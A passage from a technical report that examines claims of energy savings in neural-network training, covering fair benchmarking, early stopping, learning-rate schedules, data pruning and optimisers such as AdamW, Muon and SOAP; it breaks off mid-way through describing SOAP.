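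Both methods have to run on the same hardware, and their software has to be equally good. If the measurements come from the chip's own sensor, both methods have to run on the same individual card. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. Its organisers wrote every task in two programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch. In one task, the same algorithm at first took 127 minutes in JAX and 213 in PyTorch, although the two programs did the same calculations. After the organisers improved the code, it took 136 minutes in JAX and 122 in PyTorch. A new method can easily beat an old one by a similar margin just because its code is better.

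A fair comparison needs more than one run of each method, because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so results vary between runs. In AlgoPerf, the baseline optimiser reached the target accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, within the time limit in some runs and fell just short in others, so a single run could have shown either success or failure.

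### Why loss curves mislead in the middle of a run

Comparing the losses of two runs is fair only after both have completed their learning-rate schedules. Large updates make fast progress early on, but they keep the parameters jumping around good values. As the schedule shrinks the updates, the parameters settle and the loss falls further.

A model with a single parameter x shows why. Suppose the loss is ½hx², which is lowest at x = 0. A batch is only a sample of the data, so the gradient at each step is hx plus random noise with variance σ². With plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate η, x keeps wandering around 0, and the average loss levels off at

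**ησ² / (4 − 2ηh)**

When ηh is small, the remaining loss is about ησ²/4, so cutting the learning rate by 90% eventually removes about 90% of it. Using the low rate from the start would be slow, because each step closes only a fraction ηh of the distance to 0. Real networks and AdamW are more complicated, but the trade-off is similar.

Comparing loss curves at the same hour can show a speed-up that doesn't exist if the runs have learning-rate schedules of different lengths. For example, two runs might use the same optimiser and peak learning rate, with cosine schedules that fall to zero over 5 hours in one run and 10 hours in the other. After 5 hours, the short run's learning rate is zero, while the long run's is still at half its peak. The short run will probably have the lower loss at that moment, even though the method is identical and the long run will end with a better network.

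In published work the mistake is usually harder to spot. Kaddour and colleagues describe a typical case, in which researchers train a baseline and a new method for the same number of steps and spread each learning-rate schedule over those steps. The new method takes less time per step, so it finishes first, and the researchers compare the two at that moment, before the baseline has finished its schedule. If the new method takes 25% less time per step, the baseline's learning rate is then still at about 15% of its peak. Kaddour's team found this kind of mismatch in the original papers on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backpropagation and Sophia, four of the six methods they tested.

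Researchers can compare training methods fairly by fixing a budget in advance, fitting every method's schedule to it, and comparing only the finished networks. Measuring the energy each method needs to reach a target this way requires several complete runs of different lengths per method. The result is the energy of the shortest run that reaches the target.

### Six methods against a properly trained baseline

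Kaddour and colleagues applied this remedy to six methods meant to speed up language model training. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and doubles its depth partway through by copying the layers, so the early steps take less compute. Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers at each step, more often later in training and deeper in the network.

Selective backpropagation calculates the loss on a large batch of examples and trains mostly on those with the highest loss. RHO-loss also selects examples with high loss, but first subtracts the loss of another model trained on separate data. This helps it avoid mislabelled or meaningless text, on which every model does badly.

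The remaining two, Lion and Sophia, are optimisers. Lion, found through an automated search, uses only the sign of each update. Sophia adjusts the updates using periodic estimates of how sharply the loss curves, and its developers claimed it was twice as fast as AdamW.

The team trained two older kinds of language model on a single GPU: a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and T5-Base, which turns one text into another. In the main tests, each method had budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and the learning rate decayed fully by the end of each budget. The models saw less than one epoch of web text.

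The team measured budgets in "reference system time" so that they could use whatever machines were available. They timed an average step of each method on a reference machine (an RTX 3090 for BERT, an A100 for T5) and multiplied that time by the number of steps in the run. If a step takes half a second on the reference machine, a 6-hour budget allows 43,200 steps, however fast or busy the computer running the training is. A method whose steps take 0.6 seconds gets only 36,000. Converting reference system time to energy would also require knowing each method's power draw on the reference machine.

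The table gives average scores over three runs. The BERT scores are for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The T5 scores measure how closely the model's answers match reference answers on a wide range of written tasks.

| Method | BERT, 6 h | BERT, 12 h | BERT, 24 h | T5, 6 h | T5, 12 h | T5, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
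| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backpropagation | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | not run | not run | not run |
| RHO-loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | not run | not run | not run |
| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

With 24 hours of training, no method clearly beat the baseline. Layer stacking scored 1.1 points higher on BERT, but the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 across three runs.

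Layer stacking helped in shorter runs. On T5, it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, while the baseline scored 38.3 after 12, so it reached 38.3 in at most half the baseline's training time. But it didn't reach 39.5 with any of its training budgets. Whether layer stacking saves energy therefore depends on the target score.

The two methods that select examples have to run the network on many examples they never train on. At the setting the team used, selective backpropagation keeps about half the examples it scores. By the 6N rule, it uses 4N operations per token to score two examples and 6N to train on one, which is 1.67 times the normal computation. The measured slowdown was about 1.7 times. Even in a 12-hour test that didn't count the time spent selecting batches, neither method clearly helped. The validation loss was 2.21 for the baseline, 2.23 for selective backpropagation and 2.19 for RHO-loss,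 but RHO-loss scored slightly worse on GLUE.

Layer dropping may have originally succeeded because its developers repeated the training data unusually many times. They trained for 186 epochs on a small dataset, enough for a network to overfit, meaning that it learns the training examples too closely and gets worse on new text. When Kaddour's team trained for about 180 epochs on a reduced dataset, the baseline overfit and layer dropping prevented this, which is a real benefit but a different one from faster training.

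The evidence against Lion and Sophia is weaker. The team described both as about equal to AdamW on BERT. That fits their results on SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests than GLUE, but on GLUE both scored clearly below AdamW. For Lion on BERT, the best learning rate and weight decay were the highest values the team tried, so better settings may lie outside their search. Sophia crashed with its developers' recommended settings until the team changed the number format, and even then it needed more tuning. It showed no speed-up even when the team didn't count the computation it uses to estimate curvature.

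These results come from small models trained for at most a day on one GPU. The BERT model trained for 24 hours scored within about three points of the original BERT on GLUE, so the runs were long enough to produce decent networks. However, they provide little evidence about training that lasts for weeks.

### The AlgoPerf competition

In the AlgoPerf competition, developers enter and tune their own methods, which reduces the risk that an outsider sets up a new optimiser badly. In the first round, reported by Kasimbeg and colleagues, each entry trained networks on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules, on machines with eight V100 GPUs. The organisers fixed the network, the data and a target for each task, and timed how long each entry took to reach the target. For ResNet-50, the target was an error rate of at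 most 22.6% on held-out photographs. Entrants could change the optimiser, the hyperparameters, the selection of examples and the batch size. The organisers also tested the entries on altered versions of the tasks, which they drew only after the entries were final.

The competition had two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants supplied one range or list of hyperparameter settings for all the tasks. The organisers tried five settings on each task and counted only the fastest run. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median. Under self-tuning, any search for good settings counted towards the entry's training time, and entries had three times as long to reach the target.

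A version of Distributed Shampoo, entered by a team from Meta, won under external tuning. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different parameters vary together. Shampoo took 28% less time on average than the baseline, NadamW, which is a close relative of AdamW. The saving ranged from about 5% on one of the speech recognisers to 57% on the molecule task. Neither optimiser reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and the average treats them as equal there.

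Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning category, taking 8% less time than the baseline. It keeps a running average of the parameters instead of lowering the learning rate during training, so users don't have to decide in advance how long the run will last.

These results partly revise the conclusions of *No Train No Gain*. Most new methods still did not beat a tuned baseline. Only five of the ten externally tuned entries and one of the five self-tuned entries did. But Shampoo kept its advantage in a fair test, and two newer optimisers, SOAP and Muon, build on related ideas.

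The competition didn't measure energy. On fixed hardware, 28% less time means 28% less energy only if average power stays the same. The five tuning trials probably affect total energy more than this time saving does. On the seven tasks that both completed, the self-tuned Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline, and it needed one run instead of five. If all five trials ran for as long as the fastest, the total energy for a new task would fall by about 82%. This estimate excludes the energy developers used to find good default settings, which they need to do only once.

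Fair testing takes a lot of computing time. Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or 394,000 GPU-hours. That is more GPU-hours than the main training run of Olmo 3 7B took, although the chips were older and much slower. For later rounds, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend three repeats instead of five and no altered tasks. They also suggest adding tasks the first round lacked, such as training a language model to predict the next token.

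### Does Mono-Forward use 41% less energy?

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for the backward pass, requires keeping every layer's outputs in memory until the pass reaches them. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) proposed giving each layer its own classification loss instead. A small extra matrix turns the layer's outputs into a score for each class. The computer calculates the loss from those scores and updates only that layer and its matrix. In Spyra's implementation, the layers train one after another, each using the outputs of the finished layers below it.

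Spyra compared Mono-Forward with backpropagation on fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers, tuning both methods and running each three times on an A100. On CIFAR-10, Mono-Forward used 41% less energy (3.17 watt-hours against 5.35) and was slightly more accurate (62.3% against 61.1%). It used 13% less energy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 12% less on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), but 10% more on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

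The 41% energy saving combines two effects of similar size. Mono-Forward used 21% less energy per pass through the data, and it stopped after 38 passes, counted across all its layers, while backpropagation took about 51. The number of passes depends on the stopping rule, which ended training once results on held-out data had stopped improving for a while.

*Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Spyra and Dzwinel, 2025), a later study, examined this in almost 1,000 runs. When Mono-Forward made as many passes as backpropagation on CIFAR-10, it used 20% less energy, close to the earlier figure per pass, but was 1.1 percentage points less accurate. When each layer could train until it had gone 20 epochs without improving, up to a limit of 100 epochs, Mono-Forward reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for backpropagation, but used 3.2 times as much energy.

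Neither test shows how much energy the two methods need to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, because their accuracies differ in both. Mono-Forward presumably needs between 80% and 320% of backpropagation's energy to match its 62.5% accuracy. The comparison is clearer on CIFAR-100, where the two methods' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other after equal numbers of passes. Mono-Forward used 12.5% less energy there.

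Even that saving may not carry over to convolutional or language models, because the small networks left the A100 mostly idle. In the later study, backpropagation kept the chip busy for 11.5% of the time on average and Mono-Forward for 6%. When both methods made the same number of passes, their runs took about the same time, and Mono-Forward saved energy by drawing less power, for example 63 watts instead of 77 on CIFAR-10. Spyra and Dzwinel expect this difference to shrink when the chip is busier.

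Depth is a bigger obstacle for language models. To train one layer, the computer first has to run the data through all the finished layers below it. Take a network with N parameters in L equal layers, and suppose every layer trains on every token once. The forward passes then take N(L + 1) operations per token and the gradients another 2N, so the total is

**N(L + 3)**

compared with 6N for backpropagation. The two are equal for three layers, but with 32 layers, a common number for a 7-billion-parameter language model, Mono-Forward needs almost six times as many operations. Storing each layer's outputs would avoid the repeated work. But for 140 billion tokens and layers 4,096 numbers wide, the outputs of a single layer would fill more than a petabyte in a 16-bit format.

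The extra matrices would also be much larger in a language model. With 10 classes and 2,000 units in a layer, a matrix has 20,000 parameters. A language model's classes are all the tokens it can output. With 100,000 tokens and the same 4,096-wide layers, each matrix would have about 410 million parameters, roughly twice as many as the layer it is used to train.

Neither study tested Mono-Forward on convolutional networks. The closest evidence comes from Cascaded-Forward, which also trains separate classifiers at several depths. In the later study, it used 3.0 to 7.1 times backpropagation's energy on convolutional networks and was 17 to 19 percentage points less accurate on the two CIFAR datasets. The same version had appeared to save 19% on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study. Anyone classifying these photographs would choose a convolutional network anyway, since Spyra and Dzwinel's reached 85.6%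 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation.

### A saving of more than a hundredfold

Models too large for one GPU's memory have to be divided among several. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU calculates part of the layer's output and then exchanges it with the others. *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (Seal, Alam and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called phantom parallelism. Each GPU compresses its part of the layer to a few numbers, between 2 and 16 in the energy tests, and sends only those. This reduces communication, but it also changes the network, which has far fewer parameters because connections between parts on different GPUs pass through a narrow bottleneck.

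The team trained two versions of a simple two-layer network on the Frontier supercomputer until both reached the same loss. The conventional version always had 537 million parameters.

| GPUs | Tensor parallelism, energy (kJ) | Phantom parallelism, parameters (millions) | Phantom parallelism, energy (kJ) | Saving at equal GPU count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82 | 71 | 12 | 86% |
| 16 | 151 | 37 | 28 | 82% |
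| 32 | 298 | 21 | 89 | 70% |
| 64 | 581 | 13 | 282 | 51% |
| 128 | 1,183 | 13 | 1,040 | 12% |
| 256 | 3,114 | 36 | 1,612 | 48% |

The paper's headline energy saving of about 50% is for 256 GPUs. Seal and colleagues also report a saving of more than a hundredfold, but this compares the conventional network on 256 GPUs with the 71-million-parameter phantom network on 8. The exact ratio is 266, and most of it comes from using fewer GPUs. Moving the conventional network from 256 GPUs to 8 cuts its energy use by a factor of 38, and switching to phantom parallelism cuts it by another factor of 7.

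Even 8 GPUs are probably too many for this network. At 4 bytes each, its 537 million parameters need about 2 gigabytes, or under 9 with gradients and the two running averages that AdamW keeps, and each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory. A sensible baseline would run on a single GPU without tensor parallelism, so there would be no communication between GPUs to reduce.

The savings at equal GPU counts are also hard to interpret, because the two networks differ in size. On 256 GPUs, phantom parallelism used slightly more energy per epoch than tensor parallelism. Its entire saving came from reaching the target in 232 epochs instead of 453. A conventional network with 36 million parameters might have done the same, but the comparison didn't include one. Both methods also used the same hyperparameters instead of ones tuned for each, and each setting has a single energy figure, with no spread across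 repeats.

The task was artificial. The network had to imitate a calculation based on a matrix of 268 million random numbers. Phantom networks with only 13 million parameters reached the target loss. A network that small cannot store 268 million independent numbers, so reaching the target cannot have required learning the full calculation. Seal and colleagues warn against assuming that their savings will carry over unchanged to more complex networks.

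## How much accuracy is lost by training for fewer epochs or on less data?

Each doubling of the training data doubles the energy but lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling did. For the 7-billion-parameter example, the table uses the formula refitted to Hoffmann's data.

| Training tokens | Energy, chips only | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 0.4 MWh | 2.37 | |
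| 35 billion | 0.7 MWh | 2.29 | 0.084 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 MWh | 2.22 | 0.065 |
| 140 billion | 2.9 MWh | 2.17 | 0.050 |
| 280 billion | 5.8 MWh | 2.13 | 0.039 |

Training on 70 billion tokens instead of 140 billion halves the energy and raises the predicted loss from 2.17 to 2.22. An untrained model that can output 100,000 different tokens starts with a loss of about 11.5, so the first 70 billion tokens lower the loss by more than 9 and the next 70 billion by 0.05. Lowering it by another 0.05 would take about 215 billion more tokens.

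The constant 1.82 in the formula is loss that training cannot remove. Halving the data raises the rest of the loss by 14%, a larger percentage increase than in the total loss.

### When a small rise in loss matters

A rise of 0.05 in loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability, typically 10.8% instead of 11.4%. If the same happened at every token of a ten-token answer, the model would be 40% less likely to produce that answer word for word. The rise makes no difference on a multiple-choice question as long as the right option still ranks first. The average also doesn't show which tokens got worse, so a model may predict common words as well as before but have lost rarer facts.

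Task scores are often too noisy to show how much accuracy is lost by stopping training early. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, from three sizes of the open language model Pythia. One checkpoint was from step 80,000 and the other from the final step, 143,000, so stopping at the first would have avoided 44% of the training. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the extra training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 1.8% to 3.0%, lowered the 2.8-billion model's from 8.5% to 6.7%, and left the 6.9-billion model's at 6.8%. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so the apparent decline amounts to three problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, all three models improved, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points. The models solve so few problems that these tests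 can barely measure the effect of the last 44% of training.

### Three ways to train for less time

Training for fewer epochs can mean cutting a long run short, planning a short run, or using validation results to choose when to stop. These practices give different accuracy for the same energy.

Stopping a run before its learning-rate schedule finishes wastes part of the energy spent. The losses in the table above apply to runs with a schedule of the right length.

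Budgeted training avoids this waste by fixing the amount of computation first and fitting the whole schedule into it. Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2020), in *Budgeted Training*, compared schedules under different budgets on tasks that included classifying images and videos and finding objects in photographs. A simple straight line from the peak learning rate to zero worked well across tasks and budgets:

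**η(t) = η₀ × (1 − t/T)**

Here η₀ is the peak learning rate, t the current step and T the number of steps in the budget. Halving the budget halves T, and the learning rate still reaches zero on the last step.

The drawback is that the developer must choose T before training starts. An alternative is to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a final cooldown, which lets the developer decide late when to finish. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that this performs about as well as a cosine schedule. Testing several training lengths also takes less compute. Separate runs of 70 and 140 billion tokens process 210 billion in total. If the cooldown takes up the last fifth of each run, the shorter run can start from the longer run's checkpoint at 56 billion tokens and process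 only 14 billion more, for a total of 154 billion.

### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training based on the network's results on held-out data. The usual rule is to measure the validation loss after every epoch, save the parameters whenever it is the lowest so far, and stop once a set number of epochs (the patience) pass without improvement. The developer then uses the last saved parameters.

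Waiting to see whether the model will improve uses energy. If the best epoch is the twelfth and the patience is ten, training lasts 22 epochs and 45% of the energy goes to epochs that the developer throws away. Validation uses little energy because it needs only the forward pass. For a dense network, a validation set one tenth the size of the training set adds about 3% to the operations.

A short patience wastes less energy but may end training during a temporary setback. *Early Stopping — But When?* (Prechelt, 1998) compared stopping rules in 1,296 training runs of small fully connected networks. The slower rules improved results on new data by about 4% on average, but took about four times as long.

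Early stopping can also end a run too soon. The validation loss may level off while the learning rate is still high, and the run then stops shortly before a planned drop in the rate would have lowered the loss again. Picking the best of fifty noisy validation scores also tends to overstate the network's accuracy, so developers need a separate test set to get an unbiased estimate.

Early stopping suits networks that overfit. A language model that keeps receiving new text seldom overfits, so its validation loss usually keeps falling until the schedule ends. If the stopping rule uses a noisy task score instead of the loss, it ends training at an almost random point. Amer's team tested this on the HumanEval scores of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion tokens. With a patience of 10 checkpoints, the rule saved 93% of the training FLOPs, and the resulting model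 solved five fewer problems than the finished model. With a patience of 20, it saved 70%, and the model solved two fewer. With a patience of 50, it never stopped the run early.

### What the last part of a run buys

*The Energy and Carbon Footprint of Training End-to-End Speech Recognizers* (Parcollet and Ravanelli, 2021) shows how returns can diminish late in training. Of several systems trained on a university cluster, one, a transformer, produced half of its training emissions while lowering its word error rate by a final 0.3 points. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. Emissions on a single cluster roughly follow electricity use, so about half the training energy went into that 0.3-point improvement.

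This finding is not about language models, though people sometimes quote it as if it were. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* (2026) describes it correctly and adds that explicit energy analyses are still fairly rare in speech processing. Whether 0.3 points is worth the energy depends on the system's final error rate. Going from 2.8% to 2.5% removes about one error in nine, while few users would notice a change from 20.3% to 20.0%.

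Domingo Reguero, Martínez-Fernández and Verdecchia (2025) report a larger saving in *Energy-efficient neural network training through runtime layer freezing*, with 56.5% less energy used and accuracy 2.4% higher in relative terms. They trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, on 12 collections of images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The convolutional layers were already trained on ImageNet and stayed fixed, so only the fully connected layers at the end changed. A program forecast the accuracy of later epochs from the previous four to decide when to stop training. Every ten epochs, it could also freeze all but the last layer, which cut the energy per epoch by about 16%.

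Most of the saving comes from the choice of baseline, which ran for 50 epochs. Accuracy levelled off after 10 to 15 epochs on average, and the team chose 50 because it was far beyond that point. They found no significant trend in accuracy from epoch 18 onwards. Training for 18 epochs every time would have saved 64% without any forecasting, although a developer would need earlier runs to know that 18 was enough. The team trained on each collection only once and simulated the stopping afterwards from saved results.

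The stopping rule has a stranger problem, which is that it depends on the unit of energy. It divides accuracy by the energy used so far and stops when this score is falling by 1 per epoch. Suppose the accuracy has levelled off at a and each epoch uses energy e. After n epochs the score is a/(en), which falls by about a/(en²) per epoch, so training stops at

**n = √(a/e)**

Domingo Reguero and colleagues measured energy in kilowatt-hours, and their epochs averaged about 0.00077 kWh. At 50% accuracy, the rule stops training after about 25 epochs. If the same energy were expressed in watt-hours, it would stop training within the first epoch. A sounder rule would have the user specify how much accuracy a kilowatt-hour is worth.

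Some default training lengths leave less room for cuts. In *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of five small vision models, starting from the developers' defaults. They first tried between half and twice the default number of epochs, but this affected accuracy so much that they narrowed the range to within 25% of the default. A developer whose training length is already sensible should expect a saving closer to what this narrower range allows than to 56.5%.

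### Fewer training steps, more attempts per question

Amer and colleagues used their language-model checkpoints to test another way of stopping early, in which a partly trained model makes up for its lower accuracy by trying each problem several times. A TinyLlama checkpoint from about 8% of the way through training, given eight attempts per problem, scored 0.45 points higher on HumanEval than the finished model did with one attempt. The paper's headline saving of 92% of training FLOPs comes from this comparison. The saving falls to 85.5% after counting the extra attempts needed to test checkpoints during training. The finished model still scores higher when both models get the same number of attempts.

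The eight-attempt score also overstates the practical benefit, because a problem counts as solved if any of the eight programs passes the tests, while a user without such tests has to pick one. Amer's team examined this with a 3-billion-parameter model given extra training on mathematical text. After 10 billion extra tokens, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 54% of the questions, but when a second model scored the attempts and chose one, only 19% of the final answers were right. After 50 billion tokens, the model got 15% right with a single attempt and 38% when the second model chose from 16. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 93 questions, so the earlier checkpoint's 19% with 16 attempts would be 18 correct answers, against 14 for the later checkpoint's 15% with one.

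Chance may also have inflated the 92% saving. With eight attempts, TinyLlama scored 1.4 points below the finished model's single-attempt result after 6.7% of training, 0.45 points above it after 7.6%, and only 0.2 points above it after 30%. Real progress would be unlikely to follow that pattern. Choosing a checkpoint because it scored well makes the saving look larger than it would be on new problems.

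The extra attempts move the computation from training to inference, and the total saving disappears once people have used the model enough. Let r be the share of the original training compute that still takes place, λ the factor by which inference per question becomes more expensive, and D the number of tokens in the full training run. Each token takes 6N operations in training and 2N in inference, a ratio of 3, so stopping early saves computation overall as long as

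**tokens served with one attempt per question < 3D(1 − r)/(λ − 1)**

Amer's team used a ratio of 6 instead of 3, which doubles the limit. For TinyLlama, with D = 2 trillion, r = 0.145 and λ = 8, the corrected limit is about 730 billion tokens, or 1.4 billion 512-token answers. A research model may never generate that many, but a popular chatbot would do so quickly.

The paper also gives a limit of about 70 billion answers, but that figure is based on a λ of 1.2. Eight attempts would take only 1.2 times as many operations as one if the computer processed the question once and the answer made up about 3% of the tokens. These figures all come from operation counts, and nobody has measured the energy.

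### Did energy quadruple between 40 and 80 epochs?

In one reported experiment, long training runs seemed to use far more energy than the number of epochs would predict. Cortes and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a collection of eye photographs, and energy use grew roughly in line with the number of epochs up to 40, then nearly quadrupled at 80. They describe 40 epochs as a threshold beyond which energy efficiency gets much worse, and this result was part of the reason they chose 40 epochs for their later comparison of seven classifiers.

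Doubling the epochs from 40 to 80 should roughly double the energy, because every epoch puts the same images through the same operations. For the total to quadruple, epochs 41 to 80 would have to use three times as much energy as epochs 1 to 40, but in nearly all of the training runs that Domingo Reguero's team checked, an epoch's energy use didn't depend on the epochs before it. The fixed amount of energy used at start-up would make the ratio slightly less than two.

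Something else must therefore have changed, but Cortes and colleagues don't identify it. The longer run may have shared its GPU with another program, whose power use the sensor would have included. It may have read its images from slower storage, or run on a different machine. Or more of the network may have been trained in the later epochs. People who retrain an existing network often freeze most layers at first and unfreeze them later. A frozen layer at the bottom of the network needs only the forward pass, so unfreezing the whole network could raise the operations per epoch almost threefold. That would match the reported figure, but there is no evidence that it happened here.

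*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) shows that energy use can differ greatly between runs with the same number of epochs. In 100-epoch runs on the same dataset, going from one GPU to four cut the processors' energy from 18.9 to 6.7 kWh because the run finished sooner. With more than four GPUs, total energy generally rose again. Recording the time and average power of each epoch would show whether the second half of an 80-epoch run was slower or drew more power. Until those measurements exist, the reason to stop at 40 epochs is that accuracy has stopped improving.

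### Fewer epochs for language models, and repeated data

Developers commonly train image classifiers for dozens of epochs, so they can drop some and still show the network every image. A large language model sees most of its training text about once, so halving its training means leaving out half the text.

Repetition matters again when good text runs out. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on different mixes of new and repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how repeats lose value, they replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data:

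**D_eff = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]**

Training for four passes over the same text is about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. The equivalent is about 10.6 times as much for 16 passes and 15.2 times for 40 passes, and it never exceeds 16.4 times, however many passes are made.

Training on repeated text uses as much energy as training on the same amount of new text. Sixteen passes therefore use 51% more energy than training on enough new text to get the same result, and 40 passes use 2.6 times as much. Up to about four passes, the difference is small enough that a developer deciding how long to train can mostly ignore whether the text is new.

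In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to get more out of limited data by using more computation, so their methods generally increase energy use. They trained models on 200 million tokens and found that adding epochs or parameters eventually caused overfitting. They delayed this with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, at about 30 times its usual strength.

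### Choosing which data to leave out

Training on less data does less harm if the missing examples were the least useful ones. Data pruning scores every example and removes those that score badly. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* that keeping the hard examples works best when there is plenty of data, but keeping the easy ones works best when there is little, because the network still has to learn the typical cases.

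Pruning a dataset saves energy only if the number of training steps also falls. A developer who removes half the images and then trains for twice as many epochs uses the same energy as before. Many pruning studies report accuracy at a given dataset size, but readers can infer little about energy use from this unless they also know the length of the training run.

Choosing takes energy as well. Suppose a language model with M parameters scores all D tokens in a collection, and a model with N parameters then trains on a fraction f of them. Scoring takes 2MD operations and training takes 6NfD, compared with 6ND for training on everything. The total is lower only if

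**M < 3N(1 − f)**

If the scoring model is as large as the model being trained, the developer must discard more than a third of the data to save any energy. With a scoring model one tenth the size, the threshold is about 3%. Some methods score each example by its gradient, which also requires a backward pass and triples these thresholds. These figures exclude the energy used to train the scoring model and any loss of accuracy.

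In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute used to select data when they fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further for a particular purpose). The more powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute, and methods that used less compute usually did better. Scoring text by a model's loss was worthwhile when the model being trained was about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradient methods needed a ratio of about 10. Selective backpropagation and RHO-loss, which choose examples throughout training, were also not the best use of a fixed amount of compute in Kaddour's tests.

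Data selection is more worthwhile when many training runs reuse the selected data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a large language model rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. They ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens and kept 1.3 trillion. Small models trained on the selected text needed about a tenth as many tokens to match the MMLU scores of models trained on two older web collections. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the kind of test that educational text should help with most.

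Running the classifier took 6,000 H100-hours. Training the 7-billion-parameter example took only 4,100, so filtering the whole collection for that one run would make little sense. But 6,000 H100-hours is less than 3% of the GPU time that the main training run of Olmo 3 7B took, and anyone who downloads the filtered text doesn't need to run the classifier.

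## Do optimisers that converge faster save energy?

Training on fewer examples saves energy but usually raises the loss. A better optimiser could avoid that trade-off by reaching the same loss in fewer steps. Muon and SOAP, two of the leading alternatives to AdamW for language models, do this in most tests. But they also require more computation per step, which can cancel the saving.

### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP work

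Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. A layer with c inputs and r outputs has an r × c matrix W, and its gradient G has the same shape.

AdamW ignores this layout and treats each parameter separately. For a parameter w with gradient g, it keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and of the squared gradient (v), then updates w:

**m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g**

**v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²**

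**w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw**

η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ control how far back the averages reach, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay strength. Dividing by √v makes a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW stores two extra numbers per parameter, and its arithmetic is negligible compared with the forward and backward passes.

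AdamW treats parameters separately, which can lose information. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a gradient with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This is the sum of a strong pattern of size 10, in which all four parameters move together, and a weak pattern of size 0.1, in which the two on the diagonal move in the opposite direction to the other two. On the first step, AdamW's division turns every entry into 1, which leaves only the strong pattern in the update.

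Muon keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix and orthogonalises it before each update. Any matrix can be split into patterns like those in the example, each with a strength called a singular value. This split is written M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Orthogonalising sets them all to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. In the example, the update becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both patterns in equal amounts.

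Calculating the split directly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeated matrix multiplication, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M down so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

**X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X**

where a, b and c are now fixed coefficients. Each round changes a singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the patterns themselves alone. With the textbook values a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a singular value of 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33 in the first three rounds and passes 0.99 in the eighth. Muon uses coefficients that get close to 1 sooner, often in five rounds.

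For a square matrix with n rows, one round takes about 6n³ operations, or 6n per parameter. The forward and backward passes take 6 operations per parameter for each of the B tokens in a batch. With T rounds, Muon therefore adds a fraction

**extra arithmetic ≈ T × n/B**

That is about 4% for layers 4,096 wide, five rounds and batches of half a million tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) used 16 rounds, but its batches of 25 million tokens would lower the figure to 0.3% at the same width. Muon stores one extra number per parameter, compared with AdamW's two.

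SOAP runs Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay, in a rotated coordinate system:

1. It keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the gradients of different outputs, and of different inputs, vary together.
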